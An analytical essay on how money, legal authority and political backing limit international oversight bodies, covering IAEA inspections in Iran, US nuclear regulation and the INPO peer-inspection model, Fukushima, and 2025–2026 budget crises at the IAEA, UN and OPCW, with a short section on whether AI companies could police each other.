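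More authority did not require many more visits. By mid-2025 the agency had applied a revised planning method to 45 of the countries with the broader conclusion, and the expected number of field activities stayed the same or fell in almost all of them. Inspectors who can ask about a country's whole nuclear programme have less need to keep rechecking its best-known parts. But the planners had to stay within existing resources, so these figures do not show how many visits they would have chosen with more money.

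Countries with an old version of the small quantities protocol are at the opposite extreme. This simplified arrangement dates from 1974 and is meant for states with little or no nuclear material. It suspends the agency's right to inspect and the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a stricter text, but each country has to accept the change. Thirteen countries still had the old version in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them. More money could not solve this problem, because the IAEA has no right to send inspectors to these countries.

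In countries outside the Additional Protocol, inspectors are limited by their authority, which only those countries' governments can extend. In countries under the protocol, time and skilled staff matter more, because inspectors have more kinds of information to examine and may visit more places.

### Paying for the 2015 Iran deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal gave the IAEA a large new job at short notice. Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear work in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors had to verify that Iran kept to its limits on uranium enrichment and stocks, monitor mines and mills, and apply the Additional Protocol, which Iran would follow provisionally.

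The IAEA was already short of money for monitoring in Iran. It had spent about $14 million there in 2013, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal*, and an interim agreement then added about $1 million a month to the cost. The agency once estimated that work under the interim agreement would cost €5.5 million up to June 2015. It could find only €500,000 by rearranging its work, and asked members to donate €4.6 million.

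For the full deal, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2015) estimated an extra €9.2 million a year:

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Applying the Additional Protocol | €3.0 million |
| Inspectors for the deal's other commitments | €2.2 million |
| Other costs of verifying those commitments | €4.0 million |

That was about 7 per cent of the safeguards department's regular budget in 2016. Donors were to cover the full cost of the inspections until the end of that year, and the Director General asked the Board to authorise the work "subject to the availability of funds".

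Five months into the deal, *Vigorous Verification in Iran* (Hibbs, 2016) reported that the members had paid the whole amount for 2016 and that the agency planned to move €5.2 million a year into its regular budget from 2017. According to Hibbs, the agency planned the move because it did not want its work in Iran to depend on the whims of a few donors, and because many members were unwilling to donate. Most people assumed that the United States would pay if nobody else did, which would have made the inspections look like an American project.

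Staff were harder to find than money. The IAEA planned a team of 70 professionals for Iran, including 45 inspectors. To help fill it, the agency transferred 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions, according to GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. Hibbs found that this left the agency about 20 inspectors short worldwide. Inspectors in Iran averaged 110 days a year in the field, compared with the usual 80. At that pace, a full team of 45 would do the work of about 62 inspectors on a normal schedule.

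Some officials from member states told Hibbs that the quality of the agency's judgements elsewhere might already be suffering, and that its routine reports would not reveal this. A decline would therefore be hard to confirm, but it is a plausible effect of the deal, and the deal's budget did not account for it. GAO noted that the agency hoped to make up for the missing inspectors with remote monitoring and with experts paid by their own governments.

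The deal also had gaps in authority. Iran promised not to do certain work on the design of a nuclear explosive, but the agreement did not assign anyone to verify that promise. If Iran refused access to a site, the parties had a procedure to resolve the dispute within 24 days. GAO listed the procedure as a possible difficulty because nobody had yet tested it.

The deal broke down after the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, not because of these weaknesses. Wasil and colleagues recount that IAEA reports had found Iran in compliance before the withdrawal. Iran kept to the terms at first, then began to exceed them, and in February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. A shortage of staff limited the inspectors' work, but how long they could continue it depended on political backing.

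### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

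The agency's knowledge of Iran's material deteriorated quickly. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks started. At 60 per cent, it would contain about 265 kg of fissile uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors had verified nearly all of it. Iran announced a new enrichment plant on 12 June, but the bombing began before their visit, and they do not know exactly where the plant is.

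Iran and the agency agreed on steps for resuming inspections in September 2025. By February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant under construction, Newsday reported, but they had not entered any of the bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and fieldwork stopped again. In June the Director General told the Board that inspectors had returned only to the power station at Bushehr, and that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites (IAEA (2026)). Seals and cameras cannot help with uranium that someone may have moved or buried, and inspectors need a list of items to plan their sampling.

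Money explains almost none of the agency's inability to monitor Iran. In November 2026 the agency described itself as "fully prepared to resume its safeguards activities in Iran at short notice", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). It also kept its legal rights, since Iran's safeguards agreement remained in force, but it had no way to make Iran honour that agreement.

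The Board tried to apply the missing pressure by referring Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026. After the previous referral, in 2006, the Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed several rounds of sanctions when Iran refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). By 2026 the great powers no longer agreed on what should follow a referral. Russia and China, which hold vetoes, joined Iran in condemning the new one as lacking a legal basis, and the Arms Control Association considered Council action unlikely.

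The Director General asked Iran for immediate access at a Council meeting that October, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). On 19 November inspectors still had not entered the bombed sites, and the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Iran's foreign ministry argued that the alleged breach resulted from the American and Israeli strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador called safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". Iran, which fears that what it tells inspectors will reach its enemies, also cited continuing American threats and objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme.

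Part of this is reasonable. The agency itself thought Iran too dangerous for its staff in June 2025, and a precise account of where the uranium is could help someone bomb it. But the Board's finding came before the first strike and concerned undeclared material and activities that Iran had failed to explain. Iran also refused inspections at undamaged sites several times in the autumn of 2025, which danger at the damaged sites does not account for.

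Since June 2025, the inspectors have been held back mainly by a lack of political backing. They need either a government willing to admit them or a Security Council united enough to penalize refusal, and they have had neither. They now also lack information, mainly because they cannot get in.

### Has the IAEA failed?

Critics can fairly say that the IAEA is good at monitoring countries that have nothing to hide but has a poor record against secret programmes. Its inspectors missed Iraq's before 1991, and an opposition group exposed Iran's in 2002. Libya admitted to a weapons programme in 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the IAEA later judged was very likely an undeclared reactor. In each case the agency learned the most important facts from others.

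North Korea is the best counterexample. In 1992 the agency's laboratory analysis of swabs showed that the country had separated plutonium on more occasions than it had declared. Drawing on American satellite photographs, the agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council in 1993. Despite this warning, governments could not agree on a way to stop North Korea, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

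Defenders also point to the countries that never built nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Inspection can explain only part of this, because many countries gave up the idea after an ally promised to protect them, or because a bomb would have cost too much. Nobody can know how many governments decided not to cheat because they expected inspectors to catch them.

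The choices of states that cheated offer some indirect evidence that safeguards made the quickest route to a bomb, using declared nuclear material, unattractive. Iraq spent years and a great deal of money on secret enrichment, and turned to its declared fuel only when it was in a hurry and expected a war. Iran also built its first enrichment plant in secret. A government that expected inspectors to overlook missing material would have had less reason to take on the expense and risk of hidden plants. However, Iraq's declared fuel would have been enough for only about one weapon, so it would have needed enrichment plants for a larger arsenal anyway.

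## What the nuclear safety record shows

The IAEA can require most governments to let it count a reactor's fuel, but it has no general right to check whether the reactor is safe. Governments left accident prevention to their own regulators, which license and inspect each plant and can order it to shut down. Internationally, there are only standards, a treaty, visits by invitation and an association of plant operators, none of which can close a reactor.

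### Standards, reports and visits

Under its statute, the IAEA writes safety standards and helps members apply them on request. The standards apply to the agency's own operations, but they bind a state only if that state adopts them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses them as reference documents because its own rules are more detailed and mostly older, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. The NRC still tells staff who write or revise a guide to consider the IAEA's standards, and new guides normally list the ones that staff considered. A country building its first reactor has more reason to adopt the standards, since it would otherwise have to write its own rules.

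The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, requires each party to report every few years on how it meets the treaty's obligations. The other parties read the report, send questions and discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The treaty does not provide for inspectors or penalties.

This peer review can be very gentle. In 2023 the other parties listed six challenges for the United States. Four began with "continuing" and a fifth with "sustaining", so the United States could meet most of them by carrying on as before. A country new to nuclear power may get tougher advice, since the United States has one of the most experienced regulators in the world.

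Visits examine regulators in more depth. In 2010 a team assembled by the IAEA reviewed how the NRC oversees reactors and made two recommendations and 20 suggestions. A second team visited in 2014, closed one recommendation and 19 suggestions, and added a new suggestion. The United States addressed the remaining items in a letter to the IAEA in 2016. One of the six challenges in 2023 was deciding when to host another such visit.

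The IAEA also sends teams to individual plants, and the United States aims to host a team every three years. The NRC may cut some of its own inspections at a plant that hosts a team, which gives the operator a reason to volunteer.

### How companies pay for their own regulator

The IAEA's safety work is small compared with the organisations it advises. The figure for Constellation, the largest American reactor operator, is its revenue, which measures the company's size rather than its spending on safety.

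| Organisation | Year | Amount | Multiple of the IAEA programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, nuclear safety and security | 2026 | €42.8 million ($47 million) | 1 |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American operators' association | 2025 | About $110 million | 2.3 |
| NRC | 2026 | $971.5 million | 21 |
| Constellation | 2024 | About $23.6 billion | 500 |

The IAEA figure includes about €7 million for security, which leaves roughly €35 million for safety and emergency work worldwide. The NRC had a little under 3,000 staff in the mid-2020s. In 2026 it expected to have about 121 fewer people working directly on tasks such as licensing and inspection, mainly because of resignations.

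Most of the NRC's money comes from the companies it regulates. A 2019 law requires it to recover its whole budget in fees, apart from some exempt activities. For the 2026 budget year that meant $818.8 million, or 84 per cent of the total, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

The NRC charges by the hour for work it does for a particular company, such as a licence review. At the 2026 rate of $337 an hour, a 10,000-hour review costs the applicant $3.37 million. Developers of advanced reactors pay a lower rate. Hourly charges bring in $188.2 million, and licence holders cover the other $630.6 million through annual fees, which they owe even if they request no work from the NRC.

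A regulator funded by its licensees could easily become dependent on them, but Congress sets the budget and the companies are legally required to pay their fees. They cannot earmark the money, as donors to the IAEA can, or withhold it after an unwelcome inspection. The fees do give the industry a reason to lobby for a smaller regulator, because every budget cut reduces what it owes.

Other protections have little to do with money. Until 1974 one American agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress then split it in two, giving regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and allowed the president to remove NRC commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Staff in designated posts may not own shares in reactor companies, and people who leave face limits on lobbying their former colleagues.

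These protections have weakened since 2025. That February, President Trump ended the NRC's exemption from White House review of its rules. In May he ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, set fixed deadlines for decisions and cap its hourly charges. In June he dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

The NRC's fee caps took effect in August 2026. They make costs predictable for applicants, but a review that runs into problems can stop generating fees before it is finished, which puts some pressure on staff to finish quickly. At the agency's 2026 conference, a speaker announced that the "NRC is open for business" and measured success largely by new licensing, though the speaker also mentioned safe regulation (NRC 2026). At present, the government threatens the NRC's independence more than the companies that pay the fees do.

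### Operators who inspect each other

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company licensed to run or build a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from operators for 18 to 24 months, and in 2025 it expected to borrow about 650 more people for short assignments. Its inspectors are therefore often people who run similar equipment at another plant.

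A team from INPO or its international counterpart visits each plant about every two years. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies, compares the plant with standards that go beyond the law, and scores it from 1 to 5. It reports the result to the company's chief executive in person. If the company does not respond, INPO can go to the board of directors and eventually suspend the company's membership.

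The score also affects what a company pays for insurance. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own. *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (Captive International, 2024) reports a ratings agency's finding that this insurer covers essentially all nuclear utility property in the United States. An operator in conflict with INPO would therefore have few other insurers to turn to.

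INPO keeps its plant reports secret, on the theory that staff speak more frankly to colleagues if nothing will reach the press. The NRC publishes its assessments. Davies (2026) reports in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* that five of the country's 95 reactors fell into the second of five categories for 2025 and would need extra inspection. Secrecy probably helps INPO find problems, but it prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

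The operators cooperate because one company's accident can hurt all of them. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," a utility executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The Price-Anderson Act makes part of that shared risk law. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every U.S. reactor operator must contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. A company with five well-run reactors could owe about $800 million for an accident at another company's plant.

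A simple example shows why sharing costs can lead to inspection. Suppose ten operators agree to split the cost of any accident equally, and an accident would cost $10 billion. One of them runs its plant carelessly. Inspecting and fixing that plant would cost $50 million and would lower the chance of an accident by one percentage point:

Saving for the whole group: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

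Saving for each operator: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

No operator would spend $50 million to save itself $10 million, but if all ten pay $5 million each through a common body, each saves $5 million overall. However, sharing the cost gives a careless operator less reason to be careful, because the others will pay nine-tenths of the bill. A pool without inspections could therefore make accidents more likely.

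Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, argues that this arrangement created INPO. He calls Price-Anderson a "suicide pact" and considers INPO's inspectors much better than the NRC's. The law helps explain why members stay, but it explains less about why they joined. In 1979 an operator could owe at most $5 million per reactor under the pool. Operators had more to fear from the public and Congress, which might have turned against every plant in the country.

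INPO also probably could not do without the NRC. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the case of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose management INPO had criticised for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. The shutdown made INPO's criticism harder to ignore, and when INPO told the company's board that its top managers were to blame, they soon left.

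INPO reports that American plants now run at record levels, with the median plant available more than 93 per cent of the time and workers' radiation doses near their lowest ever. Nobody can say how much of this is due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same decades and there is no group of American plants outside INPO to compare. INPO has also had lapses. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor the NRC had noticed the damage.

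The NRC rarely uses fines. Between 2022 and 2024 it issued 30 notices for significant violations at operating reactors and no civil penalties. The lack of fines may mean that plants broke few important rules, or the regulator has become reluctant to punish. The power to shut a plant down probably matters more than notices or fines, since a closed reactor earns no revenue.

After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, operators around the world copied the American model by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, with members on both sides of the Cold War. WANO also sends teams of 18 to 25 experts to plants and keeps their reports confidential. But no single regulator backs it and there is no worldwide pool of liability, so a member that ignores its advice risks less than an American company that ignores INPO. INPO shares much of its guidance with WANO, although American export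 controls have reduced how much it can share in recent years.

### Japan before Fukushima

In June 2007 an IAEA team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). NISA belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The reviewers raised this problem only mildly, finding NISA "effectively independent" of the ministry's energy promotion agency and suggesting that the law could reflect this more clearly. They also recommended that Japan clarify how NISA's role differed from that of the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body that wrote safety guides.

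Japan kept its nuclear regulator, NISA, inside the industry ministry. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake sent a tsunami about 14 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a wave of less than six metres. The water knocked out the power that the cooling systems needed, and three reactors melted down. More than 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

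In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima accident "manmade" and described a case of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The regulator, NISA, and the operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but NISA did not make TEPCO act. The commission also found that regulators had told operators they did not need to plan for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification for that decision.

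NISA had the authority it needed and could have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. The IAEA could not order anything, but the power to do so would not have helped much in 2007, since its own reviewers had accepted that NISA was independent enough. The reviewers depended on an invitation from the government they were judging, and on what its officials told them during a short visit. A harsher report might have given reformers in Japan something to cite, but it might also have made other governments less willing to invite a team.

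TEPCO also belonged to WANO, whose reviews at that time focused on how people ran a plant and did not cover its design. A review team could therefore praise the control room operators without checking whether the sea wall was high enough. After the accident, WANO added some design questions to its reviews and decided to hold them every four years instead of every six.

Japan does not fit the argument about shared costs well. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, so all the operators paid heavily for TEPCO's failure. They had as much financial reason as the Americans to check on one another, but they had not done so effectively. Tohoku Electric, a neighbouring company, had already protected its Onagawa plant by building it on much higher ground, and the plant survived although it was closer to the centre of the earthquake. American operators behaved differently partly because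 they had already had an accident. Companies that do not believe an accident will happen have little reason to inspect each other, however much they would all lose.

Japan did not change the regulatory structure, which the 2007 IAEA team had criticized only mildly, until after the Fukushima disaster. In 2012 it replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. An IAEA team reviewed the new regulator in 2016.

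### The amendment that failed

In December 2013 Switzerland proposed adding a paragraph to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land outside the plant for a long time. The paragraph's last sentence was contentious because it applied the same objectives to existing plants, and owners of old reactors might have had to pay for large alterations.

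Two-thirds of the parties voting at a review meeting agreed to call a conference on Switzerland's proposed amendment, and the conference met for a day in Vienna in February 2015. A two-thirds majority could also have adopted the amendment (elEconomista, *US, Europeans row over post-Fukushima nuclear safety step*), but the parties chose to proceed by consensus (IAEA, *Diplomatic Conference to consider a Proposal by Switzerland*, 2015). This gave every government a veto, and the amendment failed.

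Diplomats blamed the United States for the amendment's failure, according to Reuters' *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (2015). Opponents of the amendment said American companies had already spent billions of dollars on improvements since Fukushima. Hans Wanner, the head of the Swiss regulator, thought the opposition was mainly political, because some governments could hardly have got a changed treaty through their parliaments. He also thought many countries feared the cost of refitting old plants. A European diplomat said the opponents were concerned about national sovereignty.

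The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which keeps the Swiss objective for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. The principles are meant to guide governments "as appropriate", and the NRC states that the declaration "does not establish new requirements".

Wanner still called the result a success in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety*. Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the conference and later became the IAEA's Director General, warned against splitting the parties into two tiers with different duties. His concern was reasonable, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it, and the countries with the oldest reactors could have stayed out. The declaration, however, was accepted by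 every party at the conference. They also agreed to report on how they follow it, and the 2026 American report does so under several articles of the convention.

The drawback was that a government breaks no rule if it decides an improvement is not reasonably practicable. European Union members had already gone further in July 2014, when they put a similar safety objective into binding EU law. They have a common court and were used to accepting joint rules, and most of the convention's parties have neither advantage. Peer pressure in Vienna can get governments to explain themselves and borrow ideas that cost little, but the evidence that it can make them spend large sums on old plants is much weaker.

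### Would AI companies police each other?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds the works on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic. Some propose requiring developers to show in advance that risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear operators do. Others recommend a single public regulator, with private auditors checking a company's management and security while public experts handle the most dangerous model tests. One proposal would have companies settle beforehand which incidents they must report.

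Hatz also discusses nuclear liability law as a model. It typically makes the operator responsible for an accident, limits the total it can owe and requires insurance or a government guarantee. If AI companies had to insure each other in a similar way, they would have a direct financial reason to care about a competitor's safety tests. Without such a law, a careful company may lose business after a rival's accident, but it may also gain the rival's customers.

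Like nuclear operators in 1979, AI companies could all face strict rules after a serious accident at one of them. Inspection by competitors would be much harder in AI, however, because a visiting engineer from a rival company might learn how to build a better model. An engineer visiting another utility's nuclear plant learns how to maintain a pump better, which most utilities do not compete by keeping secret. INPO forbids members to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but AI companies would find that rule difficult to enforce when the information is worth billions. Independent testers such as METR avoid this problem, although they have less experience of running the systems than a competitor's staff would.

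Hatz also reports that people disagree about the risks of AI far more than they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Japan's operators did not act on a danger that they thought remote, and AI companies may do the same. Even companies that take the danger seriously would need a way to penalise members of their group that refuse to cooperate. INPO can threaten to suspend a member because an American operator needs insurance and an NRC licence to run its plant. An AI company that left a voluntary safety club could keep selling its models unless an insurer or a government made membership a condition of doing business.

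## What happened when members froze budgets or stopped paying

A government that stops paying an international body risks losing only its vote, and only after about two years, whereas an American reactor operator that leaves INPO may lose its insurance. Governments have stopped paying often enough to allow a rough comparison of what happens when a body's funding shrinks but its legal powers stay the same.

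| Case | Shock | What the body cut | What it protected | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, since the 1980s | Members froze the budget | Equipment, hiring | Routine inspections | More plants to inspect, more money from donors |
| UNESCO, since 2011 | The United States stopped paying 22 per cent of the budget | About a fifth of planned spending | Work on treaties and standards | Palestine joined |
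| UN, 2025–2026 | Large arrears, then a smaller budget | About 2,900 posts, peacekeeping troops | Payroll, the yearly meeting of leaders | A wider reform programme |
| IAEA, 2026 | Cash due to run out in mid-August | No public sign of a halt | Inspections | War in Iran |
| OPCW, 2026 | A quarter of the budget missing | Operations from December | Too early to say | A cooperative government in Syria |

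### Four decades of frozen budgets

In the 1960s the large Western contributors began consulting one another, in a club called the Geneva Group, about the rising cost of international bodies. Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, recount that in the 1980s the group started imposing zero real budget growth throughout the UN system, whatever a body's task, and later moved to zero nominal growth. Members made exceptions, as in 2003, when they gave the IAEA its first substantial real increase since the 1980s, mostly for safeguards.

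If the IAEA's budget stays at €442.1 million while prices rise by 3.8 per cent a year, the adjustment its members refused for 2026–2027, the gap grows like this:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget that keeps up with prices | €458.9 million | €476.3 million |
| Frozen budget | €442.1 million | €442.1 million |
| Shortfall | €16.8 million | €34.2 million |

By 2027 the frozen budget buys about 7 per cent less than it did in 2025. The shortfall for 2027 alone equals a fifth of the regular budget for verification.

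Rising wages strain the budget further, because the IAEA does not set its own pay scales. If pay rises by 3.8 per cent in 2027, the staff who cost €324.1 million in 2026 would cost €336.4 million. The Director General's ceiling on staff spending, 75 per cent of running costs, would allow only about €327 million. The agency would have to employ nearly 3 per cent fewer people, most likely by leaving posts empty.

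Governments that wanted a particular programme paid for it separately. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, complained in 2008 that years of zero budget growth had left the agency with failing infrastructure and dependent on money with conditions attached. Donors paid for 90 per cent of its nuclear security programme at the time, according to UN News' *Short of funds and resources, UN nuclear agency at crossroads, warns chief* (2008). The share is still about 85 per cent in the plans for 2026.

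Donors cannot easily pay for more inspectors, however. IAEA officials told the American audit office GAO that the agency had a policy against using voluntary contributions for inspectors' salaries. WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA* explains that the regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors. The policy protects inspectors from donor influence, but it also means that donors are not supposed to make up for a budget freeze by funding inspectors, as they can for other staff. The 2015 Iran deal seems to have been an exception, since donors covered its inspection costs in the first year.

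The freeze's effect on the quality of the work is harder to judge. In 2007 ElBaradei told the Board that after an accident "we would be hard-pressed to carry out core functions", and that the agency no longer had top-grade equipment for detecting secret activity (Business Recorder's *IAEA might fail in atom crisis* (2007)). He was asking for money, so he had reason to exaggerate. But a freeze is likely to leave an agency with outdated equipment, because nobody outside notices when it keeps using an old spectrometer.

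Many members that dislike a budget freeze vote for it anyway. In May 2026 the EU (2026) told the IAEA's budget committee that consecutive budgets with zero nominal growth meant cuts in real terms and could not last without harming the agency's programmes. It then accepted the next such budget "in the spirit of consensus". When members insist on unanimity, the government that wants to spend least has the most bargaining power.

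### How the IAEA got past August

In September 2023 Rafael Grossi, Director General of the IAEA, told its Board that the agency would run out of money in a month and that he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights". Members owed more than €200 million, and 44 per cent of them were in arrears, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the United States and China owed the most. Grossi thanked the American ambassador for letting the agency use some money "in a creative way" to get through the month.

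The IAEA kept up its fieldwork in 2023 and 2024, but the number of vacant professional posts rose by more than a third in the two years to June 2025. The agency seems to protect inspections, which treaties require it to carry out, and to save money on hiring. That works for a while, but an agency that fills posts late will eventually have fewer experienced inspectors.

The next crisis built up slowly. The agency was already in a "serious liquidity situation" in November 2025, when the EU (2025) noted that all its own members had paid in full. The EU (2026) reported that €124.2 million in contributions for 2025 or earlier was still unpaid the following May, and called the increase unprecedented. The 2023 figure was higher only because it dates from September, when members still had over three months to pay that year's bill. Late payment had used up the agency's cash but had not yet reduced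 its work, and it spent 99.8 per cent of its regular budget in 2025, a higher share than the year before.

In June 2026 Grossi told the Board that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half the members, including some of the largest, had not paid that year's contribution, according to the EU's *Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Carlson and Tilemann report that he warned the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations without significant payments soon.

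The agency did not shut down in August. The Board met in September, and inspectors worked at the Bushehr power station from 12 to 15 September, as Liechtenstein (2026) reported in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Some mix of late payments and postponed bills presumably kept the agency running. On 9 September, Carlson and Tilemann described the crisis as ongoing, and they noted that rescheduling work has a cost even when the money arrives late.

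After two warnings of closure in three years and no closure, members may ignore the next one. A larger reserve would make such warnings rarer. The secretariat has proposed raising its working capital fund to one-twelfth of the regular budget, or about €37 million. That would help when many small contributors pay late. But the United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the budget each year, roughly €199 million, and the fund would cover less than a fifth of that amount.

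### Chemical inspectors with access and no money

The OPCW is smaller, and its crisis developed faster. Its Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that the organisation was in a "precarious situation", and she told staff that its largest contributor had not yet paid in full for the year. Deutsch attributes the gap largely to the United States. If the American share were set at the UN scale's 22 per cent ceiling, it would be about €18 million of an €83 million budget, and could account for most of the roughly €20 million missing.

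Dallafior ordered every branch of the secretariat to suspend operational activities from 1 December while it assessed the situation and revised its plans for 2027. She said that without the overdue money, the OPCW would have to pause planned work or risk failing to meet its financial obligations, according to *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

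The work at risk includes destroying banned munitions in Syria. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) describes how Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up its declared stockpile, while President Bashar al-Assad kept using chemical weapons. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government has made important progress in clearing what he left, and Dallafior visited Damascus in October 2026. But that same month, Koblentz warned that the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

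The OPCW may have to stop its work in Syria for lack of about €20 million, even though the current government wants the weapons found. For more than a decade, the OPCW had money for Syria, but the previous government deceived it. More money would now pay directly for destroying weapons there, whereas it would not get the IAEA into Iran's bombed sites. The chance to destroy the weapons may be brief, since governments change and old munitions leak or go missing.

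### The UN cuts posts and still runs short

Facing large arrears and a shrinking budget, the UN Secretariat abolished about 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026. In October the Secretary-General, António Guterres, put the total reduction at 3,116 posts, but said the effect on staff was "much smaller than what could be imagined". The UN had begun planning a year and a half ahead, encouraged people to leave voluntarily and moved others to new jobs, according to UN News' *'Need for UN has never been greater,' UN chief says* (2026).

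Peacekeepers had less time to adjust. In October 2025 Guterres asked missions to cut spending by 15 per cent and send home a quarter of their uniformed personnel. To stay open, the Secretariat borrowed $250 million from its working capital fund for the September payroll, then $226.9 million from a special account and $130 million from closed war crimes tribunals (Navarro 2026, *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*). It still almost ran out of cash that December.

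Abolishing posts could not make up for the UN's unpaid dues. The 2026 budget is about 7 per cent smaller than the one before, a saving of some $260 million, but in October 2026 members still owed $1.46 billion in regular dues, more than five times that saving. One member owed over 90 per cent of it, India's representative said in PTI's *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). He did not name the member, but it was evidently the United States.

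An old accounting rule made the arrears worse. The UN had to credit unspent money against its members' next bills, even when the money was unspent because members had never paid it. Suppose A withholds its €4 million from the body with four members and a €10 million budget, so the body spends only €6 million. The rule treats the missing €4 million as savings and shares it among all four members, so A gets a credit of €1.6 million although it paid nothing. The other three get credits totalling €2.4 million and together owe only €3.6 million the next year. If A withholds again, the body has €3.6 million in cash for a €10 million budget.

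The United States received a credit of about $65 million for 2024 in this way, according to *'UN risks going broke by August end'* (Louis, 2026). On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return only savings it holds in cash. Otherwise, it would have given up $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of its regular budget. The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, cautioned that the change was not a fix and compared the UN to a boat that can now reach the coast for repairs, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

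Ramanathan also said that the UN would have no cash after August and would save the September meeting of world leaders by "scrounging around and stopping other payments". That September the United States paid $827 million, and by October China had paid its regular dues in full. Despite the shortage, the UN's AI panel, which needs little money to do its work, still published its first brief that month.

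### Why a large payer can be late for years

Carlson and Tilemann say that the only sanction for not paying the IAEA is losing the vote, and they think this has so far been enough to deter prolonged default. It does little to deter late payment. Suppose A always pays its €4 million exactly one year late. Its arrears never exceed one year's contribution, so it never comes near the limit for losing its vote. The body still needs a permanent reserve of €4 million to replace the missing cash, but a reserve of one-twelfth of its budget would hold only €0.8 million.

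The rule also measures arrears against a member's own contributions, so the largest payer can owe the most before reaching the limit. D, which pays €0.15 million a year, reaches the limit at €0.3 million, a loss that would barely affect the body's budget. A reaches it at €8 million.

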